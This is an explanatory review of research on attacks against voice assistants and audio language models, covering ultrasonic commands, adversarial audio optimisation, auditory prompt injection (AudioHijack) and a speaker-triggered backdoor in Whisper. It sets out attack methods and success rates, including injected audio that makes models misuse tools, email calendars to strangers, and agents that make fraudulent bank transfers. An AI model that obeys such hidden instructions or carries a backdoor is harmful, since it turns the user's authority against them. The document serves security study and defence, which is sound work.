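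Ning and colleagues built a smaller transmitter that fits in a travel bag. Its 12 speakers sit behind a 3D-printed acoustic metamaterial, a structure whose internal shape blocks audible leakage and concentrates the ultrasound. In tests on 12 phones and smart speakers, attacks from 8.85 metres succeeded 76 per cent of the time on average. That distance is more than 30 times the 27 cm range of DolphinAttack's portable version, which used a phone, a small amplifier and a single ultrasonic transducer (which converts an electrical signal into ultrasound).

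Specialised equipment can be cheap. The parts that Zhang and colleagues added to the phone cost less than $3. It is harder for an attacker to place the equipment near the victim and aim it at the microphone than to buy it.

### Obstacles and competing voices

Ultrasound travels in a narrower beam than ordinary speech, and solid objects easily block it. Roy and colleagues could attack a device inside a house from outside through open windows, but not when the doors and windows were closed. They left open whether a more powerful transmitter could overcome this. Li and colleagues found that a 3 cm change in position noticeably changed the sound a microphone recovered.

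In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent ultrasound through a tabletop, so they did not need a clear path through the air. They attached a transducer costing about $5 to the underside of the table, and the vibrations reached a phone lying on top. To confirm that the signal was not travelling through the air, they blocked a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape. This stopped an airborne ultrasonic command, but the command sent through the table still worked.

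The table's material then limits the attack. It worked through metal, glass and fibreboard but failed on the plastic table. It also worked along the full length of a 30-foot (about 9-metre) aluminium strip. The attacker still has to hide equipment under the table beforehand.

Yan and colleagues also hid a microphone there to hold a conversation with the assistant. They first told the phone to lower its volume, then had it read out a text message containing a login code. At low volume, room noise covered the replies beyond about 50 cm, but the hidden microphone could still pick them up. None of the five volunteers in the laboratory heard or felt the attack if they did not look at the screen. Five people are too few to establish how often owners would notice, but the experiment shows that an ultrasonic attack can involve more than one command.

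Background noise also affects ultrasonic commands, because the recogniser has to pick out the recovered speech from the other sounds the microphone records. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on an Apple Watch, the command to turn on airplane mode worked every time in simulated office noise, but only 30 per cent of the time in simulated street noise. The shorter command "Hey Siri" still worked 90 per cent of the time in the street noise.

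A person talking can be an even greater obstacle. Li and colleagues played ultrasonic commands to four phones and measured the share of characters the recogniser got wrong. It averaged 10.8 per cent when nobody was speaking but rose as high as 96 per cent when a user's voice overlapped the command. Yan and colleagues had better results sending ultrasound through a table, where a short command worked at least 90 per cent of the time during loud conversation. They attribute this to the table, where the ultrasound's energy is concentrated. Longer messages were less reliable, and the assistant sometimes added words from the conversation to the attacker's text message.

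### Microphones that resist

A microphone with a very small k₂ would recover too little speech for the attack to work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the iPhone 6 Plus resisted their commands because of its microphone, and they recommend designing microphones to suppress ultrasound.

Yan and colleagues found two resistant phones among the 17 they tested, a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+. The recovered signal in both was at least 24 decibels weaker than in any of the phones that obeyed. To test whether software was responsible, they installed the same version of Android on the Note 10+ and a vulnerable Xiaomi phone, but still only the Xiaomi obeyed. They conclude that the structure and materials of the phone's body were the most likely cause, since both resistant phones had curved backs. The experiment makes a software explanation unlikely, but it doesn't separate the effect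 of the body from that of the microphone inside it.

Filtering out ultrasound before it reaches the amplifier would also help, but *MetaGuardian* notes that modifying commercial microphones and adding external filters are both difficult in practice. *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) argues that eliminating the weakness would require changes to the microphone hardware. A software update could not make those changes to devices already in use, and newer devices have not consistently included them. In Ning and colleagues' tests of their portable transmitter, the iPhone 14 Pro was the easiest target, with a success rate of 90 per cent.

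## Adversarial audio: sound that people and machines understand differently

Listeners don't hear the command in adversarial audio, but the sound is within the normal range of hearing, so a microphone that rejects ultrasound still picks it up.

### How the optimisation works

The attacker starts with an ordinary recording and searches for a small change that makes the recogniser produce text of the attacker's choice. A common way to state the problem is to find the change δ that minimises

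L(f(x + δ), y) + α‖δ‖

Here x is the original recording, stored as a list of numbers that trace the sound wave. The change, δ, is a list of the same length, and adding the two gives the altered recording. The recogniser is f, and y is the text the attacker wants. The loss, L, measures how far the recogniser is from producing that text. It is large when the recogniser assigns the text a low probability and approaches zero as that probability approaches one. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, for example its largest value. The number α sets how much keeping the change small matters compared with fooling the recogniser.

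To solve this, the attacker's software calculates whether raising or lowering each number in δ would reduce the total, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats, often thousands of times. Developers train recognisers in much the same way, but they adjust the model rather than the recording. The calculation requires the model's internal details, so the basic attack is white-box.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used this approach against Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, and it is the method behind the "0.1 per cent" attack in Gong and Poellabauer's survey. DeepSpeech divides each second of sound into 50 frames and estimates, for every frame, the probability of each letter, a space or a blank. It then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks, so that "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Carlini and Wagner's loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability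 of all the sequences that reduce to the target phrase, so the attacker doesn't have to decide when each letter should occur. With one character per frame, a second of sound can carry up to 50 characters, so a short clip can hold a long command.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of speech, chose ten wrong transcripts for each, and succeeded every time. The mean distortion was −31 decibels, which means that the peak of the change was 31 decibels below the peak of the recording. To convert this to a ratio of amplitudes, divide by 20 and raise 10 to that power:

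10^(−31/20) ≈ 0.028

The change's amplitude was therefore about 2.8 per cent of the recording's. Squaring that ratio gives a power of about 0.08 per cent, which is probably what "less than 0.1 per cent" refers to. For 95 per cent of the examples, the distortion was between −45 and −15 decibels, or between 0.6 and 18 per cent of the recording's amplitude.

Making DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence was easier than hiding a sentence in classical music, which contained no words. The first took a change of less than 0.6 per cent, and the second took about 10 per cent on average.

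### Noise, small changes and masked changes

Listeners can hear some of these sounds, though all of them are often called "inaudible". The most obvious kind is noise that listeners can hear but can't understand. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues made this kind in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016) by extracting only the features of a spoken command that a speech recogniser uses, then rebuilding a sound from them. This discards details that people use to understand speech but the recogniser does not.

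The researchers played the resulting sounds from about 3 metres away to two phones running Google's speech recogniser, and asked online workers to transcribe the sounds. This version of the attack was black-box, so the researchers adjusted the sounds by trial and error.

| Command | Phones, normal speech | Phones, altered sound | People, normal speech | People, altered sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
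| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The hidden wake word worked well, but the hidden "call 911" command failed because people understood it more often than the phones did. Carlini and colleagues had thought the recording was unintelligible before they tested it. They acknowledge that attackers judge their own recordings badly because they already know the words, and that Americans may recognise "call 911" easily.

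The commands from their white-box attack were much harder for people to understand. The attack targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser that did not use neural networks. When the team played one command 100 times through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, Sphinx recognised it 82 times. People made 377 transcriptions of such commands, and only one matched the meaning. When the team placed a command between two ordinary sentences, only 24 per cent of listeners tried to transcribe it. Most people did not take the sound for speech, but an owner in the room would still hear a burst of strange noise.

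A small change to speech or music is less conspicuous, because the listener has something else to hear. Carlini and Wagner described their changes as "nearly inaudible". But *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which 66 per cent of listeners reported background noise in examples made by the same method, compared with 19 per cent for the unaltered recordings. CommanderSong, a 2018 attack, hid commands in songs and worked through a loudspeaker against Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, but according to Qin and colleagues this required a significant change to the original audio.

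Masking can hide a change more effectively. A loud sound drowns out quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, so people hear very little of a faint hiss underneath a strong note of similar pitch. Software can estimate a recording's masking threshold, the level below which a listener would not notice an added sound. This threshold varies with frequency and over time. Schönherr and colleagues used masking against Kaldi, and Qin and colleagues against Lingvo, a more modern recogniser based entirely on neural networks.

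Qin and colleagues replaced the penalty on the overall size of δ with

average over k of max{p(k) − θ(k), 0}

where k is a narrow band of frequencies, p(k) is the level of the change in that band, and θ(k) is the masking threshold there. A change below the threshold costs nothing. The optimisation can therefore make δ fairly strong wherever the original recording covers it, and must keep it weak elsewhere.

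Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 of their masked examples exactly as intended, but only 59 per cent of the original recordings without an error. Listeners with headphones reported noise in 23 per cent of the masked examples, which was not significantly different from the 19 per cent for unaltered recordings. Listeners could still detect the changes when they heard both versions, picking the original as the more natural one 66 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

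Masking works only while the louder sound is playing. Ultrasound doesn't need masking, and VRifle, an attack by Li and colleagues, puts adversarial audio on an ultrasonic carrier.

### Why a file that works may fail in a room

Carlini and Wagner's examples worked when they passed the files directly to DeepSpeech but failed when played aloud. A loudspeaker can't exactly reproduce every sharp change in the waveform. The microphone also picks up echoes from the walls, so each measurement mixes the current sound with sound played a moment earlier. Background noise and the microphone itself change the signal further.

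Ordinary speech usually survives this treatment, but a minimal adversarial change does not. The optimisation searches for the smallest δ that works, so it tends to stop where the recogniser only just produces the attacker's text. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to affect the transcription of normal speech undid the attack. Making an example withstand such noise increased the distortion by about 10 decibels, roughly tripling its amplitude.

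The 2016 attack on Sphinx had the same problem. Carlini and colleagues first penalised waveforms that a loudspeaker could not reproduce. This was not enough, so they included the equipment in the optimisation, repeatedly playing the sound, recording it and correcting the difference. One command took 32 hours to make, and an attacker could reuse it indefinitely, but only with that loudspeaker. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) identifies the main practical weaknesses of earlier hidden commands as their dependence on particular speakers and microphones and their need for white-box knowledge.

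A more general solution is to optimise for many rooms at once. The attacker minimises the average loss

E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)]

where t is the effect of a randomly chosen room and E means the average over all such rooms. The result does not have to suit any one room perfectly, but it must work in most of them. Qin and colleagues simulated 1,000 rooms of different sizes, with the speaker and microphone in different places, and tested their examples in 100 other simulated rooms.

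Neither Carlini and Wagner's method nor the masked examples ever worked in the simulated rooms. Examples optimised to survive the echoes of many rooms succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, but every listener heard noise in them. Adding masking to these examples reduced the success rate to about 50 per cent, and 83 per cent of listeners still heard noise, compared with 6 per cent for clean recordings in the same test.

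Later papers sometimes overstate this result. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) credits Qin and colleagues with attacking Lingvo in the real world, but Qin and colleagues used only simulated rooms and say that their examples "do not play fully over-the-air". Another attack from that period, by Yakura and Sakuma, did work through a real loudspeaker, but only with phrases of two or three words. In one case, the added sound was stronger than the original audio.

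### Devil's Whisper: an attack on commercial devices

An attacker can't directly calculate the loss for a commercial voice assistant, because its recogniser is secret. Chen, Yuan and colleagues' attack, Devil's Whisper, instead uses two other recognisers: a large open-source model unrelated to the target, and a small substitute that the team trained to imitate the target on a few chosen commands.

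To train the substitute, the researchers sent about 1,500 clips of synthetic speech to the speech-to-text service that the same company sells to developers, and kept the clips it transcribed correctly. They then optimised a song against the open-source model and the substitute in turn, testing the results on the real service as they went. The open-source model supplies general features of the spoken command, and the substitute adjusts them to suit the target. Both models were necessary. Used alone, a substitute trained on more than three times as many queries produced a working example for only one of four commands on Google's speech-to-text service, and for none on Google's devices.

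The team played the altered songs, each containing the wake word and a command, to Google Assistant, a Google Home, Microsoft's Cortana and an Amazon Echo. The paper reports that 49 of 50 commands (98 per cent) succeeded. This is not the share of attempts that worked, because the team counted a command as successful if at least one altered song made the device carry it out at least twice in up to 30 plays. Ten of the 50 commands were tested on IBM's speech-to-text service instead of a device, because IBM sold no assistant. For those, the team recorded the song with a phone and sent the recording to IBM.

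The success rate per play was much lower. For 38 of the 50 commands, more than a third of the plays worked. On Google Assistant, the command to call 911 worked in 19 of 30 plays and the command to set an alarm in 4 of 30. In a separate comparison of eight commands at distances of 5 to 15 centimetres, Devil's Whisper succeeded in 46 of 80 plays, compared with all 80 for plain synthetic speech and none for CommanderSong. The longest reported distance is 2 metres, for a command telling the Echo to turn off the light.

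Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can play the song repeatedly, as malware on a phone could. But each play gives the owner another chance to notice something odd, and the changes to the song were large. Averaged over each clip, the added sound had between a quarter and a third of the song's amplitude on the Echo and Cortana, and slightly more than a third on Google's devices. That is about ten times the figure for Carlini and Wagner's speech clips, although the two papers' measures differ.

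Listeners usually noticed something odd about the altered songs but could rarely make out the commands. In a survey with 70 valid responses, they reported noise in 66 per cent of the songs and thought somebody was talking in another 16 per cent. The remaining 18 per cent seemed normal. Nobody could make out half the words of a command after hearing it once, and only 1.4 per cent could after a second hearing. When the team instead mixed an ordinary spoken command into a song, loudly enough to work about as often as the hidden ones, 43 per cent of listeners recognised it the first time.

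The listeners in the survey did not know what to listen for. According to the attack's demonstration page, *Devil's Whisper*, the hidden commands become easier to understand once someone knows the words. A suspicious owner who expects to hear "Alexa" might do better than these listeners did, though the team did not test this.

Updates to an assistant can also stop the attack. In January 2019, seven commands worked on Siri after the team woke it by hand. Most came from songs made for other companies' recognisers. By July, none of them worked. Siri also ignored seven of eight recordings of plainly spoken commands mixed with music, so Chen, Yuan and colleagues suspect that Apple had changed how Siri handled speech with music in the background. An attacker would find it hard to adapt because Apple did not offer a speech-to-text service to query.

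Devil's Whisper nearly meets the needs of Gong and Poellabauer's proposed combination. It can deliver a chosen command to an unknown recogniser, but most listeners notice noise in the song. The experiments did not involve malware, though researchers later used Devil's Whisper recordings in a combined attack on an Echo.

### When the target is an instruction

An attack on an ordinary speech recogniser only has to make it transcribe the attacker's command, which the rest of the assistant then treats as the user's request. An audio language model may produce no transcript, so the attacker has to control the model's response, which depends on everything in its input, including the developer's instructions and whatever the user has said or typed.

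In an auditory prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls only a piece of audio. The user might ask an assistant to summarise a recorded meeting or identify a song, and the altered sound makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead. This is another case of the confused deputy, because the assistant uses the user's authority on the attacker's behalf. The attacker does not need a wake word, since the user has already opened the assistant and given it the file.

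Much of the research on hidden audio and these models concerns a different problem, jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user, who controls the whole input and has little reason to hide anything. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for such attacks. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* is closer to work on hidden commands. It describes how small changes to a recording can make a model produce harmful content while the recording still sounds harmless to listeners.

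Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, carried out a systematic study of auditory prompt injection. Their attack, AudioHijack, minimises the average loss

E[L(M(x + δ, c), r)]

where M is the audio language model, c is the user's request, and r is the response that the attacker wants. The average resembles the one for playback in a room, but it covers different requests instead of different rooms, because the attacker can't know what the user will ask.

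The response r contains the attacker's instruction. For example, the model might begin by agreeing to look up the user's calendar and email it to a stranger. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece influences the next, so after that opening it tends to continue as if the user had made the request. If the model can use tools, it writes a tool call in a fixed format, and the surrounding software runs the tool.

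A model gives different weights, called attention, to different parts of its input. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that in failed attacks the model gave the altered sound less attention than the user's request, so they added a term to the optimisation to raise it. On one model, Voxtral-Mini, altered sounds optimised for a single request caused the intended behaviour only 18 to 65 per cent of the time when the request changed, compared with more than 77 per cent for those optimised for many requests.

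Some audio language models convert sound into tokens from a fixed list. A slight change to the sound may leave a token unchanged or switch it abruptly to another, so the optimisation used to create the attack has no gradient to follow. AudioHijack replaces this step with a smooth approximation while calculating the changes to the audio. It also disguises the changes as reverberation instead of adding a separate layer of noise, so the clip sounds as if someone had recorded it in a slightly different room.

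### What AudioHijack achieved

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested attacks on 13 publicly downloadable models, using full knowledge of the models' internals. They tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing, refusing the user's request, stating falsehoods, giving the user a malicious link, adopting a different persona, and misusing tools. For each attack, they optimised a 15-second clip using 100 requests and tested it with 100 others.

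Average success rates for the six kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79 to 96 per cent. One model, SpeechGPT, was much more resistant, with success rates of 15 to 42 per cent. It has only 1,000 sound tokens, while the comparable models in the study have more than 16,000. The researchers think this limited the changes the attack could make.

The tool misuse results are the most relevant to voice assistants, but only three of the 13 models could use tools. The researchers gave these models tools for searching the web, downloading files, reading a calendar and sending email. The attack made them download a file from an address chosen by the attacker in 78 to 100 per cent of trials. It made Ultravox read the calendar and email its contents in 95 per cent of trials, compared with 83 per cent for Phi-4-Multimodal and 59 per cent for Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini often prompted the user to confirm before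 it sent the email, which stopped the attack.

Chen, Wang and colleagues then attacked three commercial models through the online interfaces that Microsoft and Mistral offer to developers. The table gives the share of attempts that caused the intended behaviour.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
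| Refusing requests | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating falsehoods | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Giving a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changing persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These figures probably overstate how well the attack would work on a model that the attacker could not study. The team used only examples that had already succeeded on downloadable models. For Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, it prepared the attacks on downloadable versions of the same models. For Voxtral Small, it prepared them on Voxtral Mini, which processes sound in the same way but has a different language model. The lower success rates on Voxtral Small suggest that even this difference matters, and the researchers say that attacks still transfer poorly between unrelated families of models.

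AudioHijack did not test a phone, a smart speaker or a complete assistant such as Siri, Alexa or Gemini. It supplied the audio as files and reports no test through a loudspeaker. It therefore does not establish that a sound in a room could take control of an assistant. But many uses of these models involve files or streams, such as a video the user wants summarised or a participant's sound in an online meeting. In these cases, the attacker can deliver an exact copy of the altered audio, which is the main advantage of direct injection, without having to control the device.

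The evidence that people would not notice the changes is also weaker than for the earlier attacks, because the study involved no listeners. The researchers instead measured distortion numerically and found that the added signal was at least 28.6 decibels weaker than the audio, or less than 4 per cent of its amplitude. But they compared each altered clip with a reverberant version of the original, not the original itself. The figure therefore shows that the clip resembles a recording with an echo, and a listener who knew the original might still notice the added echo.

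The researchers also found that a 15-second altered segment succeeded against the smallest model 97 per cent of the time in a one-minute recording, but 58 per cent of the time in a ten-minute one. Lengthening the segment to 30 seconds raised the success rate to 89 per cent. Spoken commands last only a few seconds, so an attacker would need to hide the instruction in a longer piece of audio, such as music or a recorded conversation.

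### Changing the model instead of the sound

Adversarial audio changes the sound, but an attacker with access to the model can change the model instead. *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers at Imperial College London altered speech recognisers so that they transcribed most people accurately but wrote the attacker's text when one chosen person spoke. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Earlier audio backdoors used an added sound as the trigger, such as an ultrasonic tone, which the attacker had to deliver to the victim's microphone, while this one uses the victim's ordinary voice.

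The researchers first trained Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to distinguish between speakers. They then trained it to associate one speaker with the attacker's text, using two minutes of that person's real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech. The actor Judi Dench was the easiest target. The altered recogniser replaced her words with the attacker's text about nine times in ten, and replaced other people's words in fewer than 2 per cent of clips. For four other actors, the attack worked between half and two-thirds of the time. Results also varied between training runs.

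In another test, the altered recogniser added a request for a $5,000 transfer to whatever Dench said. The researchers passed the transcripts to AI agents that controlled accounts in a simulated bank. Agents running on Claude Haiku made the transfer about half the time, and those running on Claude Opus about four times in five. Zorz explains that the request appeared to come directly from the user.

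The attacker needs access while somebody is fine-tuning the model, perhaps as an insider or by compromising a supplier. This makes the attack a greater risk to organisations that use a speech model from an untrusted source than to someone whose phone picks up a suspicious song. Further training on ordinary recordings almost eliminated the backdoor in Whisper, even when the recordings included none of the target's speech, although a Qwen audio model kept a good part of its backdoor after the same training.

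Checking the sound would not reveal this attack, because the sound is the victim's real speech. Even perfect liveness detection would accept it. The evidence is in the altered model and in the difference between what the victim said and what the recogniser transcribed.

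## The combinations that have been built and tested

In 2018, Gong and Poellabauer proposed that malware could play adversarial audio. Researchers have since built several attacks that combine two techniques, either sequentially or in layers. In a sequential attack, one stage delivers the next, as when an app plays an ultrasonic command. In a layered attack, both techniques share one signal, as when an attacker puts adversarial audio on an ultrasonic carrier.

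Sequential and layered attacks tend to fail differently. A sequential attack succeeds only if every stage does, so it can't be more reliable than its weakest stage. In a layered attack, one technique can spoil the signal that the other needs. For example, an ultrasonic carrier distorts the small changes in sound that adversarial audio depends on.

### NUIT: near-ultrasound from the victim's own speaker

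NUIT is a sequential attack that hides a near-ultrasound command in an app, a web page or a video. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) describes two versions. In NUIT-1, the device that plays the command also executes it, which makes it a self-issued command. In NUIT-2, one device plays the command and another executes it, as when a computer controls a phone lying next to it. Both versions use the victim's own loudspeaker, so the attacker does not have to bring a transmitter into the room, which DolphinAttack required.

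The inaudible range of an ordinary speaker is too narrow for a DolphinAttack command. The speaker's output typically stops at about 22 kHz and most adults hear little above 16 kHz, which leaves the attacker a band about 6 kHz wide. Xia and colleagues found that Siri woke only if the recording contained speech frequencies up to 6 kHz, while Alexa, Google Assistant and Cortana needed them only up to 4 kHz. DolphinAttack uses ordinary amplitude modulation, which puts a copy of the speech on each side of the carrier. A 6 kHz command therefore takes up 12 kHz, and half of it would fall within the range that people hear.

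The two copies contain the same information, so the attacker can leave one out. Radio engineers call this single-sideband modulation. In the earlier example of a 1 kHz tone on a 25 kHz carrier, the attacker would send the tones at 25 and 26 kHz but not the one at 24. The remaining two still differ by 1 kHz, so the microphone's distortion produces the original tone. Doing the same with a whole sentence halves the frequency range it needs, so the command fits.

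The usable frequency band is narrow and depends on the speaker, because many speakers become much weaker towards the top of their range. Xia and colleagues could not use one LG phone for any attack because its speaker was so poor above 16 kHz. They also acknowledge that some young people can hear near-ultrasound.

### The time limit and the spoken reply

When an assistant detects its wake word, it mutes or turns down the device's speaker so that it can pick up the voice of the person talking. In NUIT-1, this also silences the attack. But the assistant takes a moment to process the wake word, and the attacker can play the command during that delay. Xia and colleagues measured the delay in 100 trials with each device. The shortest was 0.77 seconds, on Google Assistant, so a command must be no longer than that to work reliably on all four assistants.

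With fast synthetic speech, "open the door", "call Sam" and "read my message" were all short enough to finish before the assistant muted the device's speaker. Most phone numbers were too long. On Siri, the attack could dial up to five digits in English, nine in Chinese and three in Spanish or French. NUIT-2 has no such limit, because the assistant cannot mute a speaker on another device.

A separate problem is that an inaudible command may still produce an audible reply. iPhones have one volume setting for Siri's voice and another for music and video. Xia and colleagues used a first command to turn Siri's voice down to 6 per cent on an iPhone XR, and a second to open a door. On the other assistants, one setting controls both, so turning down the reply also turns down the next command. NUIT-2 also avoids this problem. In a demonstration, a web page on an iMac made a nearby LG phone lower its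 volume and then open a smart lock.

Xia and colleagues tried both versions on 17 devices. The table groups their results by assistant.

| Assistant | Delay before the speaker goes quiet | Obeyed its own speaker | Did so with a silenced reply | Obeyed another device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | 0.82–1.53 s | 5 of 7 devices | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Google Assistant | 0.77–0.96 s | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
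| Alexa | 0.79–0.94 s | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Cortana | 0.87–0.99 s | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

Only three phones, the iPhone 8, X and XR, acted on commands from their own speakers without an audible reply. The devices that did not respond to commands from their own speakers included two Google Home speakers and a Pixel 3. Xia and colleagues suggest that the speakers in these devices were too weak or too far from the microphones.

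The iPhone 6 Plus resisted both versions, as it had largely resisted DolphinAttack. To find out why, Xia and colleagues played increasingly loud tones to the 6 Plus and an iPhone X. The iPhone X began to distort at 73 decibels and the 6 Plus only at 115, far louder than a phone's speaker would play a NUIT command. They attribute the difference to the 6 Plus's low-gain microphone amplifier, which also made the phone worse at picking up quiet speech. When they played a softly spoken command from 30 cm away, the iPhone X recognised it every time and the 6 Plus never did.

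### How far NUIT reaches

A NUIT-2 attack from a phone usually worked only within 10 cm, but larger speakers reached further. A Samsung television controlled the LG phone from 4.6 metres and a first-generation Echo Dot from 3.5 metres, succeeding at least 80 per cent of the time. No Apple device in this test responded from more than 46 cm. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the check on the owner's voice, which tolerates little distortion in the wake word. This can't be the whole explanation, because they say Google's phone assistant makes the same check, and the LG phone, which used that assistant, was the easiest target.

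Noise reduced the success rate, but less for NUIT-1, where the speaker and microphone are in the same device. At 70 decibels, about the level of a café, NUIT-1 commands worked 70 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for NUIT-2 commands from 25 cm away. The device's volume had to be at 70 per cent or higher, and loud music in the same recording stopped NUIT-1 from working.

Compression can block an attack delivered in a video or music file, because some formats save space by discarding sounds that people barely hear. When Xia and colleagues saved the attack as an MP3, it failed on every Siri device. It still worked on the vulnerable devices that ran the other assistants, which need a narrower range of speech frequencies.

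The paper tests the sound much more thoroughly than the means of delivering it. In the iPhone experiment, the researchers played audio files on their own phone and described a malicious app only as a scenario. They also assume that the attacker has a sample of the owner's wake phrase and that nobody is using the target device, for example when an app runs in the background while the owner sleeps. GVS-Attack relied on the same opportunity nine years earlier, with audible commands. Inaudible commands reduce the risk of waking the owner, but the attack still works best when nobody is watching the phone.

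McKee and Noever (2023), in *Acoustic Cybersecurity*, followed up by testing delivery through everyday services. An Echo Dot obeyed a command hidden in a YouTube video, which suggests that enough of the signal survived the site's processing. They also sent commands through Zoom and Microsoft Teams calls, and used a cloned voice to get past Siri's check of who is speaking. They put the success rate at around 60 per cent. The longest range they report, more than 100 feet (30 metres), required specialised hardware, so it does not apply to an attack through the victim's own speaker.

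### Alexa versus Alexa

Malware is harder to put on an Echo than on a phone because Alexa's third-party apps, called skills, run on remote servers and not on the speaker. Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa versus Alexa*, found that an attacker could do without malware, because an Echo that played a recording of the wake word and a command would carry out the command.

Two ways of supplying the recording worked. The attacker could publish a skill that played an internet radio station, then broadcast commands to every Echo tuned to it. This worked from anywhere, but the owner had to open the skill, and developers could offer such skills only in the United States. Alternatively, somebody near the Echo could connect a phone or laptop to it by Bluetooth and play the recording through its speaker. Pairing took about 25 seconds and required no PIN, and the attacker could reconnect days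 later. A third method, putting a sound clip in an ordinary skill's reply, generally failed because the Echo paused the clip when it heard the wake word.

The team tested the Bluetooth route on a third-generation Echo Dot, using plain synthetic speech. The measured results therefore apply to an attacker who has been near the device at some point. As in NUIT, the Echo turned down its volume after the wake word, so short commands worked far better than long ones. None of the ten synthetic voices could get the Echo to dial a phone number.

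The researchers then discovered a flaw they named Full Volume. After one particular command, the Echo stopped lowering its volume until the Bluetooth stream ended. The table shows how this changed the results for the most successful voice. A score of 10 means the command worked more than 90 per cent of the time. The team played each command about 12 times in each position.

| Command | Echo in the open | With the flaw | Echo beside a wall | With the flaw | Echo among objects | With the flaw |
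|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Call mom" | 2 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Open a malicious skill | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Call a phone number | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The paper's headline figure of 99 per cent applies only when the attacker exploits the flaw and the Echo has at least two objects within 8 cm to reflect its sound back to its microphones. Even under these conditions, which were the most favourable, "call mom" scored 9 in the table, which corresponds to no more than 90 per cent. In other positions, the average success rate was above 50 per cent. But the favourable position was common, as ten of the 18 Echo owners in the team's survey kept their devices in such a spot.

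Esposito and colleagues used the flaw to give the Echo commands. It carried out 14 of 15 commands to turn off lights, placed 11 of 15 calls correctly, and made a purchase in all five attempts, although it once bought the wrong item. When Alexa asked for confirmation, the recording supplied a "yes" a few seconds later.

In a further stage of the attack, the Echo played a spoken command to itself that opened a malicious skill called Mask Attack, which then posed as Alexa. When the owner asked a question, the skill recorded it, got the real answer from Amazon and read it out. A second flaw let the skill stay open for more than an hour without anyone speaking to it. Mask Attack could also ask the owner for a PIN, as if Alexa needed it to complete a request, which would give the attacker a way past PIN checks.

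### The household trial

Esposito and colleagues tried the attack in three homes that already had an Echo. They replaced each household's device with their own Echo and told the participants that the study was a usability test. There were apparently about six participants, since the researchers count one user as 16 per cent.

The researchers paired a device with the Echo in all three homes without anyone noticing. They later reconnected from outside and issued commands through one or two walls, from 3 metres away in one home and 8 metres in the other two. Everyone in the same room heard the commands, and so did everyone in an adjacent room unless the door was closed. Nobody could make them out from further away, although one person thought Alexa had said something.

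When the Echo announced a new Bluetooth connection, half of the participants worked out what had happened, but none thought it was malicious. While Mask Attack was running, all of them noticed slow or wrong replies and blamed a bug. One restarted the device after seeing its light blink. The skill captured all 41 requests that the participants made.

Participants heard the commands and noticed the faulty replies, but had an innocent explanation for both. When the paper concludes that the attack "remains undetected and operative in most cases", "undetected" therefore means only that people did not recognise it as an attack. The participants also knew that researchers were testing a device in their home, which may have made odd behaviour seem less suspicious.

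### The closest test of the 2018 proposal

Because people could hear the spoken commands, Esposito and colleagues also tried disguised ones. In an appendix, they describe making an Echo play songs altered with Devil's Whisper, the method for hiding commands to commercial assistants in music. Of the experiments covered here, this is the closest to the combination that Gong and Poellabauer proposed, because an attacker controls what the device plays and the device plays adversarial audio to itself. It differs in that the target was a smart speaker, and the attacker used a Bluetooth connection instead of malware and hid the command in music instead of small talk.

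The attack rarely worked. The researchers tested 100 samples for each combination of five songs and several strengths of alteration. In the best case, 16 per cent of the samples woke the Echo at least once, and at most 2 per cent also made it carry out the command to turn off a light. Three of the five songs never produced a complete command. All the tests were done with objects close to the Echo, the position that helped self-issued speech most, and the Echo recognised whole commands only when the researchers exploited the Full Volume flaw.

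Samples that had worked once worked again about 15 per cent of the time when the researchers replayed them. An attacker would therefore need to play such a sample about seven times, on average, for one success.

The same method worked much better when another device played the songs close to the Echo. In one setting, 83.5 per cent of the samples woke it. The 16 per cent came from a different setting, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. At the strength of alteration that gave 83.5 per cent, none of the samples woke the Echo when played through its own speaker. Samples played that way began to work only at a stronger alteration, and beyond a certain strength the songs became so distorted that the success rate fell again.

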